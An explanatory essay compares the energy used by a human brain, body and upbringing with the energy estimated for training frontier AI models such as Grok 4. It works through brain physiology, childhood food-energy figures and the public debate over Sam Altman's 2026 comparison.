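# The energy a human uses to learn and the energy used to train frontier AI models

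## The comparison and the terms it uses

Comparisons between human learning and the training of artificial intelligence (AI) usually start with the energy each one uses. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, a little more than a bright LED bulb, so it uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours over two decades of growing up. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its day, takes gigawatt-hours of electricity, up to an estimated 310 for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. That is almost 90,000 times as much as the brain uses in those two decades.

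Foxxe Labs, a small blog, observes that people usually use the contrast to show either that the brain is remarkably efficient or that AI is grossly wasteful. Others predict that if a brain can learn on so little energy, better learning methods could let AI train on far less. How well the comparison supports these conclusions depends on which energy one counts for the human and for the AI model.

### Power, energy and computation

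Power is the rate at which something uses energy, measured in watts (W). Energy is the total used over a period, and its basic unit is the joule. A device that draws one watt uses one joule every second. Electricity bills use a larger unit, the watt-hour (Wh), which is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules. The prefixes kilo, mega and giga multiply a unit by a thousand, a million and a billion, so a gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a thousand megawatt-hours (MWh). A food calorie, strictly a kilocalorie, is 4,184 joules, so an adult who eats about 2,000 of them a day uses energy at a rate of close to 100 W, including the energy used by the brain.

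Confusing power with energy changes the ratio a great deal. A data center running at a steady 100 megawatts during training would draw five million times as much power as a brain. But it would use 310 GWh in about 129 days, while the brain takes 20 years to use 3.5 MWh, so the energy ratio is only about 88,000.

ChatGPT and most of its rivals are built on large language models, which are programs that predict text. A model's behavior depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. These models read text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word.

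A training run is the computation that sets a model's parameters from data. The parameters start out random. For each stretch of text, the program computes a probability for every token that could come next, then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have raised the probability of the token that did come next. After trillions of tokens, the model can write fluent text. Developers usually then train it further on example conversations, human ratings and problems with checkable answers. The final run produces the model that a company releases. Experiments, failed runs and abandoned models also use electricity, but comparisons with a brain seldom include this development energy.

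Inference is running a trained model, with its parameters fixed, to produce output, such as an answer to a question in ChatGPT. Each answer takes little energy compared with the training run, which happens once, but the energy used for inference grows with every use.

A brain has no separate training phase. A person keeps learning while answering questions, and the same 20 W powers both. Treating the first 20 years as "training" is a choice of cut-off, and a different cut-off would give a different total.

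Engineers count computation in FLOP, floating-point operations, each of them one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP lead to energy by a single division:

energy in joules = number of FLOP ÷ FLOP per joule of the hardware

In round numbers, a training run of 10^26 FLOP (a one with 26 zeros) on hardware that does 10^12 FLOP per joule needs 10^14 joules, or about 28 GWh, before cooling and other overheads. People compare energy partly because brains and computers both use it, whereas nobody can count a brain's operations the way they can count a computer's.

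### The argument in steps

The usual argument has five steps, made up of premises and a conclusion. How far each step can be relied on depends on the answer to a question about it.

1. The brain uses about 20 W, a figure that physiologists derive from the oxygen and glucose it takes from the blood. Does it hold for a brain that is still growing and learning?
2. A person learns for about 20 years. Is the brain's share of those years the whole cost, or do the body, the parents, the school and the evolution that shaped the newborn's brain belong in the sum as well?
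3. A frontier training run uses gigawatt-hours. How good are the estimates, and is one person the right counterpart to a model whose copies serve millions of people?
4. The person and the model end up with comparable abilities. Do they, and do they need comparable amounts of data to get there? Chess and Go, where people and programs play the same game, allow a stricter test than conversation does.
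5. Therefore AI learning is wasteful and could become far cheaper. How fast is the energy for a fixed level of ability falling already, and how much further could better algorithms push it?

Moving to the fifth step requires an assumption that people rarely state, that the energy gap comes from the learning method and not only from the hardware. By the formula above, a model can use more energy than a brain because its learning method needs more operations or because its hardware uses more energy per operation. Only a difference in the number of operations is evidence about algorithms. Chips that did the same work with a tenth of the electricity would shrink the ratio tenfold without changing the learning method.

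The claim that training is "wasteful" is also separate from the claim that it "could become far cheaper." Training may well get cheaper for reasons unrelated to brains, and an engineer cannot learn how to match a brain's low energy use just from knowing that it is low.

### Where the boundary falls

An accounting boundary is the rule for which energy counts on each side of the comparison. Moving this boundary changes the result, even with a single person and the simplest arithmetic. The last column compares each total with 310 GWh.

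| What counts | Power | Period | Energy | Grok 4 estimate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, to adulthood | 20 W | 20 years | 3.5 MWh | about 88,000 |
| Brain, whole life | 20 W | 80 years | 14 MWh | about 22,000 |
| Body, to adulthood | 100 W | 20 years | 17.5 MWh | about 18,000 |
| Body, whole life | 100 W | 80 years | 70 MWh | about 4,400 |

Any figure for lifetime learning energy, the energy a person uses from birth to adult competence, should state whether it covers the whole body or only the brain, and over what period. The figure sometimes given, "tens of megawatt-hours", fits the body, or at a stretch a brain over a whole life, but a brain uses only a little over 3 MWh by age 20. The constant 100 W assumed for the body is also a simplification, since a small child eats much less than an adult.

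The choice of how much of one person's metabolism to count changes the ratio by a factor of 20, but training the model still takes thousands of times more energy. Closing the gap would require a broader comparison, such as one that includes evolution on the human side or divides the training energy among the model's many users.

### Altman's remarks in New Delhi

The best-known attempt to redraw the boundary came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, on 20 February 2026. He was speaking in a session that The Indian Express hosted on the sidelines of the India AI Impact Summit. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026), Anant Goenka, the newspaper group's executive director, had put to him the claim that one ChatGPT query uses as much energy as several smartphone charges.

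Altman rejected that claim but granted part of the worry behind it. In the account of Business Today (2026), which gives the remarks nearly in full, he called concern about AI's total energy consumption fair, because the world now uses so much of it, and said that the world should move quickly to nuclear, wind and solar power. He then turned to the comparison with people, and made four points:

- It is unfair to set the energy of training a model against what it costs a person to answer one query.
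- Training a person takes energy too: 20 years of life, and all the food eaten in that time.
- Behind each person stand the 100 billion people who have ever lived, who learned to escape predators and to do science. (Their energy is a separate sum, and a much larger one.)
- The fair comparison is between the energy ChatGPT uses to answer a question "once its model is trained" and the energy a human uses, and on that measure AI has "probably" caught up.

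The first point is right. A training run uses energy once, while a human uses energy for every answer, so a ratio between the two means little. But the last point does not depend on the two in the middle. If the fair comparison begins once the model is trained, it excludes the person's upbringing as well as the model's training, so the 20 years of food and the 100 billion ancestors are irrelevant to it.

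Reporters interpreted Altman's remark differently. Business Today took it to compare a trained model with a trained human, each performing a task. The Mainstream's *Sam Altman defends AI energy use, compares ChatGPT efficiency to humans* (2026) took it to compare the energy of one ChatGPT answer with all the energy a 20-year-old has consumed in life. On the second reading, the model uses tens of millions of times less energy, but the comparison is uninformative because it counts the energy the person used to learn and leaves out the energy used to train the model. Altman had complained of the opposite mismatch. His phrase about a model that is already trained fits Business Today's reading better.

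### Has AI caught up per query?

On that reading, the claim can be roughly checked. Altman wrote in a June 2025 blog post that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours (quoted in Willison, 2025). A brain at 20 W uses that much energy in about one minute, and a body at 100 W in about 12 seconds.

The answer therefore depends on how long the person would take. Someone who recalls a fact in three seconds uses about a twentieth of the model's energy, counting only the brain. Someone who needs ten minutes to draft a letter uses about ten times the model's energy for the brain alone, and about fifty times for the whole body. In *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* (2026), an Atlantic essay reposted by the website Kritik Bakış, Matteo Wong objects that for simple queries the brain uses much less energy than even efficient frontier models. By these figures, Wong is right about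 quick questions and Altman about slow ones. Wong also wants to count the laptop or phone people use to type their prompts, but a person who writes the letter unaided probably has a laptop on too, and for longer.

The 0.34 figure is weak support for any precise claim, and the public evidence allows conclusions no stronger than "probably". Altman gave the figure in a parenthesis without explaining how it was calculated. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*, points out that it predates GPT-5 and its successors and that consumption varies with the task, such as generating an image or writing a short answer. Outsiders have little to check it against. Landymore, in *Sam Altman Fumes That It Takes Longer to Train a Human*, asks why OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon do not publish their AI energy bills if the technology is so efficient, and Gizmodo's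 *Sam Altman* mentions the nondisclosure agreements that typically silence data-center staff and business partners.

The per-query measure has another problem, which is that a brain draws nearly the same power whether or not anyone asks it a question. Giving the question to a model saves the person time but almost no food energy, and it adds the model's electricity use.

*Quote of the day by Sam Altman* (Afifi-Sabet) reports another factual criticism, that Altman ignored the 20 W on which the brain runs. This doesn't address his argument, because 20 W is a rate of energy use and Altman was talking about how many years the brain runs. Even a low power can add up to a lot of energy over a long time.

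A better objection, made in Tom's Hardware's *AI energy efficiency comparisons ‘unfair’ bleats Sam Altman* (2026), is that if human evolution counts on the human side, it should count on the AI side too, because humans with evolved brains and an inherited culture invented computers. Humans also wrote the text that language models learn from. If E is the energy used in that shared past, T the model's training energy and L the person's lifetime energy, the ratio of AI to human energy is (E + T) ÷ (E + L), which approaches one as E grows, whatever T and L are. Counting the whole past on both sides therefore makes people and models look equally efficient and hides the difference in how they learn, which the comparison was supposed to measure.

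Wong instead questions whether the comparison is relevant. He argues that people worry about AI's energy use because it contributes to climate change, and that the comparison with human food diverts attention from the gas turbines that data centers are installing. This objection is not about the arithmetic, and Altman's concession about total consumption partly answers it. Even if a model used less energy than a person on every query, the industry's emissions could still rise if people asked enough queries.

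### The moral objection

Much of the anger was about comparing people to technology rather than about energy use. Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the Indian software company Zoho, wrote on X that he did not want to see technology equated with human beings. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East quotes him as saying that technology should "quietly recede into the background". Wong similarly argues that to "train a human" is to live a life, including its failures and aimless stretches, and that equating this with product development loses sight of what a person is. He does not treat Altman's remark as a slip. Altman said almost the same thing to Forbes India, and a week earlier Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had compared training models to human evolution and everyday learning.

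The Irish Times opinion column *Sam Altman’s AI comments reveal a distinctly anti-human world view* (2026) gives the fullest version of the objection. It argues that the idea that machines make people obsolete is a category error and makes sense only if a person's worth lies in intelligence and output. It also warns that if people are the less efficient use of food, water and housing, an economy run on efficiency has reason to give those things to the machines.

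The objection Vembu and the columnist make would be equally strong whether Altman's arithmetic was right or wrong. Someone can also work out how many joules a brain uses in 20 years, as a physiologist does, without believing that joules measure a person's worth. The objection applies to using the ratio to decide who deserves resources, but the ratio remains an open question about learning.

The moral point also affects how the energy should be counted. Landymore remarks that the resources spent on people at least keep someone fed and warm. A child's food keeps the child alive and lets it grow and play, as well as powering a brain that is learning. Counting all 17.5 MWh as "training" energy ignores those other uses, whereas a training run produces only a set of parameters and waste heat. Counting the whole body's energy therefore overstates what a human uses to learn, but counting only the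 brain's leaves out the body that the brain needs to function.

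## How much energy a human brain uses while it learns

The figure of 3.5 MWh comes from multiplying 20 W by the 175,000 hours in 20 years. But 20 W is the rate for adults lying at rest, and a growing brain uses energy at a different rate. Only some of that energy goes into learning.

### How physiologists measure the brain's power

The brain stores almost no fuel, so whatever it burns has to arrive in the blood. In 1945 Seymour Kety and Carl Schmidt used this fact to measure its consumption in living people. *Brain glucose metabolism during hypoglycemia in type 1 diabetes* describes their technique as highly invasive. They put one catheter in an artery, whose blood has the same composition as the blood entering the brain, and another in the jugular vein, which drains it. Their subjects breathed a little nitrous oxide, a gas that the brain soaks up without using, and the speed of the uptake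 showed how much blood was flowing. The consumption follows from a difference:

oxygen or glucose used per minute = blood flow × (concentration in the artery − concentration in the vein)

The brain uses an average of 3.5 milliliters of oxygen a minute for every 100 grams of tissue, according to a figure from the physiologist Louis Sokoloff listed in the Harvard database BioNumbers under *Average rate of oxygen consumption of the brain*. An adult brain weighs about 1,400 grams, so it uses about 50 milliliters a minute. *Where Is the Oxygen?* quotes Kety's estimate that this is about 20% of what the whole body needs at rest. Burning sugar releases about 20 joules for each milliliter of oxygen used, so the brain uses about 1,000 joules a minute, or 17 W.

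The estimate from glucose use is slightly higher. Sokoloff's figure is 31 micromoles a minute per 100 grams of brain, according to BioNumbers' *Relationship between oxygen and glucose metabolism in normal young adult human brain*, or 434 micromoles a minute for the whole brain. Burning a mole of glucose completely releases 2.8 million joules, so the brain takes in fuel energy at about 20 W.

The two results differ because the brain doesn't burn all the glucose it takes up. Burning glucose completely requires six oxygen molecules per glucose molecule, but the measured ratio is between 5 and 5.5. According to a handbook chapter published by the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology (ACNP), oxygen use accounts for only 26.6 of the 31 units of glucose. Some of the rest becomes other substances, such as lactate. So 20 W is the rate at which the brain takes in energy as fuel, and 17 W is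 the rate at which it releases energy by burning that fuel. Both figures are in common use. *The metabolic costs of cognition*, a review by Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), uses 17 W.

Some estimates are much lower. Zimmer (2006), in *You're a Dim Bulb*, reports 10 W, a figure from the Stanford bioengineer Kwabena Boahen. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, estimate about 3 W for the gray matter of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. They count only energy that cells have already converted into ATP, the molecule that powers most of a cell's work, and roughly half the energy in glucose turns to heat before that point. Their figure is useful for studying how neurons compute, but it is a poor match for a data center's total electricity use. The equivalent for AI would be to count only the power that reaches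 some of the chips' circuits and ignore cooling, power supplies and the rest of the machine. Comparing 3 W with everything a data center draws would make the ratio of AI to human energy use six or seven times too high.

Positron emission tomography (PET) shows which parts of the brain use the most glucose, whereas measurements from the jugular vein give only one number for the whole brain. Researchers inject the subject with a modified glucose that carries a radioactive label. Cells take it up like ordinary glucose but cannot break it down past an early step, so it collects where glucose use is highest, and a ring of detectors records the radiation. PET therefore measures how much glucose cells take up and start to break down, but not how much they burn, a limitation that matters most in children.

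### The childhood peak

Children rarely have PET scans because researchers are reluctant to expose healthy children to radiation. Kuzawa and Blair (2019) point out in *Is the Energy Demand of the Developing Brain Related to Lifetime Obesity Risk?* that the only published series running from birth to adulthood covers 29 children and 7 adults. Doctors had referred these patients for medical reasons, but the scans showed no obvious abnormality.

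*Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues, 2014) combined these scans with MRI measurements of brain size, multiplying glucose use per gram by the brain's weight to get the total at each age. Per gram, a newborn's brain uses about 30% less glucose than an adult's. Use per gram reaches the adult level at about age 2 and twice that level at 3 or 4, stays there until about 9, and then declines through adolescence, according to *Glucose metabolism impairment as a hallmark of progressive myoclonus epilepsies*.

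The brain's total energy use peaks at about age 5, when the brain is almost full-sized and still burns fuel at a higher rate than an adult's. *Why do humans undergo an adiposity rebound?* (Aronoff, Ragin and colleagues, 2022) gives the peak as 167 grams of glucose a day for boys and 146 for girls. If the brain burned all of it, that would be about 30 W and 26 W.

A five-year-old's brain uses a large share of the body's energy because the body is small. Kuzawa and colleagues put that share at 66% of resting metabolism for boys and 65% for girls, and about 43% of all the energy a child uses in a day. In adults, the brain accounts for 20 to 25% of resting metabolism. Earlier researchers assumed that a gram of brain uses the same amount of energy at every age, so they placed the peak share at birth. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity of the human brain*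 still gives these older estimates, 87% for a newborn and 44% at age 5. PET data lowered the newborn's share to between 50 and 60% and moved the peak to childhood.

The most likely reason for the peak is that a young brain grows far more synapses, the connections between neurons, than it will keep. Experience then helps determine which ones survive. Synapses account for much of the brain's energy use, so the surplus increases it. *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains* partly supports this explanation. Glucose use per gram changes by a factor of four to nine over development, while glucose use per synapse stays closer to constant. In parts of the human cortex, though, glucose use per synapse is still two to three times above the baseline between about 3 and 15 years of age.

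The height of the peak is uncertain. Aronoff and colleagues checked it by using MRI to measure blood flow to the brain in 82 people from infancy to age 60. Flow peaked at 5.6 years, at a level they converted to 143 grams of glucose a day, close to the PET figure for girls. The agreement is encouraging, but the conversion assumes a fixed relation between blood flow and glucose use, and the youngest children were sedated or anesthetized.

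Oxygen measurements suggest a lower peak in the brain's energy use than glucose measurements do. At age 6, the brain uses only about 25% more oxygen per gram than a young adult's, but twice as much glucose. One explanation is that a growing brain turns part of its glucose into new tissue instead of burning it. *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations Do Not Support Elevated Non-oxidative Metabolism of Glucose Across Childhood* disputes this explanation.

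### Adding up 20 years

Because the disagreement is unresolved, the table below calculates the energy both ways, from glucose and from oxygen. It is a rough reconstruction from the figures above, with straight lines drawn between a few ages, and assumes a brain of about 370 grams at birth and 1,100 grams at age 2. The glucose estimate rises from 4 W at birth to 15 W at age 2 and 28 W from ages 5 to 9, then falls to 20 W at age 20. The corresponding oxygen estimates are 3 W, 13 W, 21 W and 17 W.

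| Age | Average power (glucose) | Energy (glucose) | Average power (oxygen) | Energy (oxygen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 9.5 W | 0.17 MWh | 8 W | 0.14 MWh |
| 2 to 5 | 21.5 W | 0.57 MWh | 17 W | 0.45 MWh |
| 5 to 9 | 28 W | 0.98 MWh | 21 W | 0.74 MWh |
| 9 to 20 | 24 W | 2.31 MWh | 19 W | 1.83 MWh |
| Total | 23 W | 4.0 MWh | 18 W | 3.2 MWh |

A constant 20 W gives 3.5 MWh for the brain up to age 20, a fair estimate that lies between the two totals. It overstates what a baby's brain uses and, on the glucose measure, understates what a schoolchild's uses, but these errors partly cancel. The brain uses more than half the energy after age 9, when its rate is falling toward the adult level. The 310 GWh estimated for Grok 4 is about 77,000 times one total and 98,000 times the other, so the childhood peak barely affects the comparison.

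### Why hard thinking costs so little

A person's brain would need most of that energy even if they learned nothing. How much does learning add?

Jamadar and colleagues conclude that a demanding task raises the brain's glucose use by only about 5% over rest, which is one extra watt on a base of 20 W. Someone who concentrated for eight hours a day from birth to age 20 would add about 58 kilowatt-hours, less than 2% of the 3.5 MWh the brain uses in that time.

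Researchers disagree about the 5%, with estimates ranging from under 1% to 12%, according to *The Role of Motivation, Glucose and Self-Control in the Antisaccade Task*. *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* cites animal experiments in which mental tasks depleted glucose in particular brain regions as evidence that effort uses energy. The total increase could still be small, because regions working on a task use more fuel while regions that are busiest when the mind wanders use relatively less. Even at 12%, the same eight hours a day would add only 0.14 MWh.

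The brain's total energy use changes so little because the brain is already busy at rest. Jamadar and colleagues attribute about 70% of the energy used in gray matter to signals between neurons, which continue even when a person is doing nothing in particular. About another 20% maintains the electrical charge that neurons need to fire. The researchers also describe theoretical work suggesting that a quieter brain would use less energy but respond slowly, while constant activity lets the brain switch to new tasks quickly for little extra energy.

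### What learning itself adds

The 5% measures the energy used to do a task, which is different from the energy used to learn from it. When someone learns, synapses strengthen, weaken, grow or disappear, and much of this happens hours after the lesson, when the person is resting or asleep. In a brain scan, the energy used for these later changes is part of the resting level. Jamadar and colleagues accordingly list memory consolidation, the process that makes new memories durable, among the processes that use this resting energy.

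Levy and Calvert estimate that about 27% of the cortex's power goes to building and maintaining synapses, including making new membrane and transporting materials. If the same share applied to the whole brain for 20 years, learning would account for about 0.95 MWh. This is a generous estimate, because some of that work only replaces parts that wear out, and the brain outside the cortex may spend a smaller share.

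The childhood peak gives a second rough estimate. If a mature brain uses 20 W to run, the energy used above 20 W between ages 3 and 20 suggests how much it takes to build one. In the glucose column, this is about 0.7 MWh. This estimate is also flawed, because adults learn too and a child's extra synapses use most of their energy carrying signals.

Experiments on fruit flies give the most direct evidence that forming durable memories uses energy. Frédéric Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki (2005), in *A Cost of Long-Term Memory in Drosophila*, trained flies to avoid an odor and then deprived them of food and water. Flies that had formed a long-term memory died about 20% sooner than the controls. Flies trained to form a different kind of memory, which does not require cells to make new protein, survived as long as usual, so it is unlikely that the stress of training caused the early deaths.

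*Estimating the energy requirements for long term memory formation* (2023), by Maxime Girard, Jiamu Jiang and Mark van Rossum, converts the flies' lost survival time into energy and estimates that storing each bit takes about 10 millijoules. At that rate, the 3.5 MWh a human brain uses in 20 years would store about 160 gigabytes. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing, estimates that human synapses can hold between 59 and 590 terabytes. Filling even the smaller capacity at the fly's rate would take more than 1,300 MWh, hundreds of times what the brain uses in 20 years. People must therefore store far less than their synapses could hold, or use far less energy per bit than a fly does, so the fly's rate can't be used to estimate the energy a human education takes.

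Van Rossum's earlier work with Ho Ling Li suggests how a brain might use less energy to learn. In *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity* (2020) they simulated networks in which every lasting change to a synapse uses energy. Ordinary learning rules wasted a lot of energy when the network had many patterns to store, because they strengthened a synapse for one example and weakened it again for the next, using energy each time. Li and van Rossum then let changes build up in a temporary form that used little energy, and made them permanent only once they grew large enough. This cut energy use several-fold. Real synapses also have both short-lived and lasting forms of change, but a simulation cannot show that they have both because it saves energy.

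These estimates put the energy that learning adds at between a few percent and a quarter of the brain's total. Counting only that part would raise the ratio of Grok 4's training energy to the brain's from 88,000 to more than 300,000, and counting only the extra watt of concentration would raise it to about 5 million. These higher ratios compare unlike things, because the 310 GWh covers everything the data center drew during training, including the work of computing predictions, which the model would also do in ordinary use. That work takes roughly a third of the computation in a standard training step, and adjusting the parameters takes the rest. Subtracting ordinary operation from both sides would therefore remove about a third of the AI's energy and three-quarters or more of the brain's. Totals are simpler to measure, and comparing them is also more favorable to AI.

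### Why the brain's learning has no meter of its own

The brain uses its 20 W for learning and everything else it does, because the same synapses carry signals and change in response to them. Nobody can turn off learning to measure how much less energy the brain uses without it, so the estimates above are very indirect.

It is difficult to decide whether to count the energy the brain uses during sleep. A sleeping child takes in no lessons, but the brain consolidates memories during sleep, and Olin-Ammentorp includes sleep among the ways people learn. Excluding it would be like excluding the parameter updates from the energy of a training run. Leaving out eight hours a day would cut the 3.5 MWh to about 2.3 MWh. Pierre Maquet and colleagues found with PET in 1990 that the brain's glucose use falls by roughly 40% in deep sleep but is close to the waking level in dreaming sleep.

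Learning also continues after 20. A doctor who finishes training at 30 has used another 1.75 MWh of brain energy, half as much as in the first 20 years. Someone who spends 2,000 hours learning a language at 40 uses 40 kWh of brain energy while studying, of which perhaps 2 kWh come from the extra effort. That small amount depends on everything the person learned earlier, much as a developer can adapt a finished model to a new task for a fraction of the original training energy. Alzforum's *As Youth Fades, So Does the Fire of Glycolysis in the Brain* reports that Manu Goyal, Andrei Vlassenko and Marcus Raichle found that the brain's use of glucose without fully burning it also changes with age, falling from a peak at 20 to almost nothing by 60.

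The energy a brain uses to learn a single skill is the hardest to estimate. A language model mostly handles text, whereas a brain also sees, moves a body and regulates breathing. Markovic, Mizrahi and colleagues (2020), in *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing*, equated the 1,000 kilowatt-hours needed to train a language model of the time with six years of a brain's energy use, and noted that the brain's figure covers all its tasks. If language accounted for only a tenth of the brain's energy use, learning it over 20 years would take 0.35 MWh, and the ratio of Grok 4's training energy to the person's would rise to nearly 900,000.

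Olin-Ammentorp argues against such a discount because the brain cannot process words without its other functions, so he counts the whole 20 W toward speech. At about 200 words a minute, that comes to 6 joules a word. His argument is convincing for the energy the brain needs to keep itself alive. It is weaker for vision or movement, since blind and paralyzed people also learn to speak fluently. But dividing up the brain's energy would require dividing up the model's as well. The same run that teaches a model English also teaches it French, programming and chemistry, and the 310 GWh figure includes them all. Counting the whole brain and the whole run avoids guessing at either share, but it compares two sets of skills that only partly overlap.

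## Adding the body, childhood, schooling and society

A brain depends on the body around it, and a child's body depends on adults who feed, house and teach it. Including the rest of the body raises the human total from the brain's 3.5 MWh to about 17 MWh, and the broadest count, one person's share of a whole society's energy, raises it to 1.6 GWh.

### The body

Olin-Ammentorp measures human learning by the whole body's energy use, about 100 W, because the whole body may help gather the information a person learns from. Over 20 years, that comes to 17.5 MWh. He equates the energy used in 25 years of life, about 22 MWh, with the energy needed to train a model with 10 billion parameters, about a seventeenth the size of GPT-3.

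Nobody uses a steady 100 W from birth. The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, reviewed studies of the energy that 1,609 healthy children used in daily life, and fitted formulas to the results. For boys, with weight in kilograms, the formula is:

kilocalories per day = 310 + 63.3 × weight − 0.263 × weight²

A 30-kilogram boy, typically nine or ten years old, needs about 1,970 kilocalories (kcal) a day, or 95 W. A 17-year-old boy needs about 165 W. The FAO then adds an allowance of about 1% of the total for the energy stored in new tissue. Almost all of a child's food goes to running the body, including the work of building tissue.

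The Global Health eLearning Center's *Energy (Calorie) Requirements of Infants, Children, and Adults* lists the FAO's figures for infants, who need as little as 22 W, and for young adults. Adding up all the years to age 20 gives 18.1 MWh for a man and 15.4 MWh for a woman. The average, 16.8 MWh, is equivalent to a steady 96 W, so the usual 100 W is a good approximation. Teenagers eat enough to make up for how little small children eat. From age six, the FAO raises its figures by 15% for very active children and lowers them by 15% for inactive ones, which changes the total by less than 2 MWh.

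### The food needed to raise a child

Anthropologists often put the food needed to raise a child at 13 million food calories, or 15 MWh. *Comes the Child before Man* (Hrdy, 2004) credits the figure to a 1994 calculation by the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and describes it as the food needed to raise children until they produce as much as they consume. But *Living with own or husband's mother in the household* (Huber, Zahourek and Fieder, 2017) cites the same work for a "surplus" of 10 to 13 million calories between birth and age 18. Hrdy's description could cover everything the child eats, while a surplus would be only the food other people have to supply beyond what the child finds or grows.

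The FAO's figures, an independent check, add up to 13.4 million kcal for a boy by age 18 and 11.5 million for a girl. *Sociality, Food Sharing, and the Evolution of Life Histories* (Lee and Boe, 2024), which uses Kaplan's data together with data on the !Kung of Botswana, estimates that raising a child to age 20 takes a net ten years of average consumption. At 2,700 kcal a day, roughly what the Aché of Paraguay consume, ten years come to 9.9 million kcal, or 11.5 MWh. Thirteen million kcal is therefore probably about right for everything a child eats but too high for the surplus that other people supply, which is probably about 10 million.

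Both numbers are estimates, not measurements of what children ate. *A Theory of Human Life History Evolution* (Kaplan, Hill and colleagues, 2000) estimates consumption in foraging societies from the food that people of each age and sex bring in. It adds up the group's food and divides the total among the members by a rule that gives the smallest children 0.3 of a young adult's share. For the Hadza of Tanzania, this method gives about 3,400 kcal per person per day, a quarter more than for the Aché, although the Hadza are smaller. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unrealistically high.

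The age of independence also varies. *The Evolution of the Human Life Course* (Kaplan, 1997) reports that people in three South American groups do not produce more food than they eat until they are 18 to 20. Hadza girls reach that point at about 15. Stopping the count at 15 instead of 18 would remove about 3 million kcal, which is a large change to the estimate but negligible next to the energy used in a training run.

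### Farms, kitchens and schools

Outside foraging societies, getting food to a child takes much more energy than the food contains. A common rule of thumb for rich countries is ten units of fuel and electricity for each unit of food eaten, though estimates differ by several units. This covers tractors, fertilizer, factories, trucks, shops, and the refrigerator and stove at home. At ten to one, the 16.8 MWh of food that a person eats by age 20 takes another 168 MWh to supply, for a total of about 185 MWh.

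Schooling takes much less energy than producing the food, so a rough estimate is enough. Plausible round numbers for the United States are 14 square meters of school floor per pupil and 200 kilowatt-hours per square meter a year for heating, cooling, lighting and equipment. That comes to 2.8 MWh per pupil a year, or 36 MWh over 13 years of school. American public schools have about 15 pupils per teacher, so each pupil's share of the teacher's food adds less than 1 MWh over the same period. The comparison holds even if the building figure is wrong by a factor of two.

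### A whole society's energy

The broadest estimate of the energy used to raise one person includes a share of all the energy society uses. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, compares Grok 4's training with the energy used per American. It uses a national total of 94 quadrillion British thermal units (BTU) a year, each about 1,055 joules, and a population of 340 million. That works out to 81 MWh per person per year, or a steady 9,200 W, as much as 460 brains use.

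Over 20 years it comes to 1.6 GWh, so Grok 4's estimated 310 GWh equals about 190 American upbringings.

| What counts, to age 20 | Energy | Grok 4 estimate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Food eaten | 17 MWh | about 18,000 |
| Food, plus producing and cooking it | 185 MWh | about 1,700 |
| The above, plus school buildings | 220 MWh | about 1,400 |
| Everything, per American | 1,620 MWh | about 190 |

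Adding the last row to the others would count farms, stoves and schools twice, because national energy use already includes them. National energy use leaves out only the energy in the food itself, about 17 MWh.

Most of the 1.6 GWh has little to do with learning. It heats houses, moves cars and runs factories, and it is large because Americans are rich. Kaplan describes a test in which an Aché man identified the calls of every bird species known to live in his region, and claimed to know others that the biologists had not yet identified. He learned all this on little more than food and firewood. An American child uses roughly 90 times as much energy but clearly does not learn 90 times as much. The per-person figure therefore measures the energy used by a whole way of life, and is only an upper limit on what an upbringing in that society could take.

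### People eat to live as well as to learn

A child's food supports living, growing and learning at once, so any division of the 17 MWh among them is a convention. Economists have the same problem with joint products, which are things that come out of the same process. For example, sheep farmers get wool and meat from the same feed, and there is no way to measure how much of the feed went into the wool.

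One convention assigns all of the body's energy use to learning, and another assigns only the brain's 3.5 MWh, about a fifth. Neither follows from physiology. A biologist might ask why human childhood is so long and uses so much energy. According to *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, chimpanzees produce as much food as they consume by about age 7, while human children in foraging societies are not self-sufficient until at least 15. If the extra years exist for learning, there is a better case for including the food eaten during them, which comes to about 11 MWh from age 7 to 18.

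Kaplan thinks long human childhoods exist for learning. Foragers live on game, roots and nuts that take years of practice to get. Among the Aché, boys aged 15 to 17 bring in 440 kcal of meat a day, while men aged 25 to 50 bring in about 7,000. Much of that increase comes after age 18, when boys already hunt about as much as grown men. But Kaplan admits the available data cannot separate skill from strength, endurance or ambition.

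Hrdy argues that long childhoods could have come first and for another reason. In her account, human mothers had help from relatives and other group members, so children could grow slowly without starving. Her best evidence is Tom Langen's comparison of 261 songbird species. Species in which helpers regularly feed the young kept feeding them for about 50 days after they left the nest, compared with about 20 days in species without helpers. A bigger brain isn't needed to explain the longer dependence of songbirds with helpers, and perhaps it isn't needed to explain that of early humans either. On this view, food-sharing made long childhoods possible, and children then used the extra years to learn.

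Even if Kaplan is right, not all of the 11 MWh should be counted as energy for learning. A 12-year-old who already knew how to hunt would still have to eat, and children produce some of their own food while they learn. According to Kaplan, Hadza boys produce about half as much food as they eat up to age 18.

### Counting the same energy twice

A teacher was once a child, and someone raised and taught that child too. Should a pupil's total include a share of the teacher's upbringing? It can, without much effect. Call the energy used directly on one child d, and let f be the fraction of another person's upbringing that each child uses up. The full total T then includes a share of an equally large total one generation back:

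T = d + f × T, so T = d ÷ (1 − f)

Thirteen years of school at 15 pupils per teacher take about 0.87 years of a teacher's work per pupil. If a teaching career lasts 30 years, f is about 0.03, and T is only 3% larger than d.

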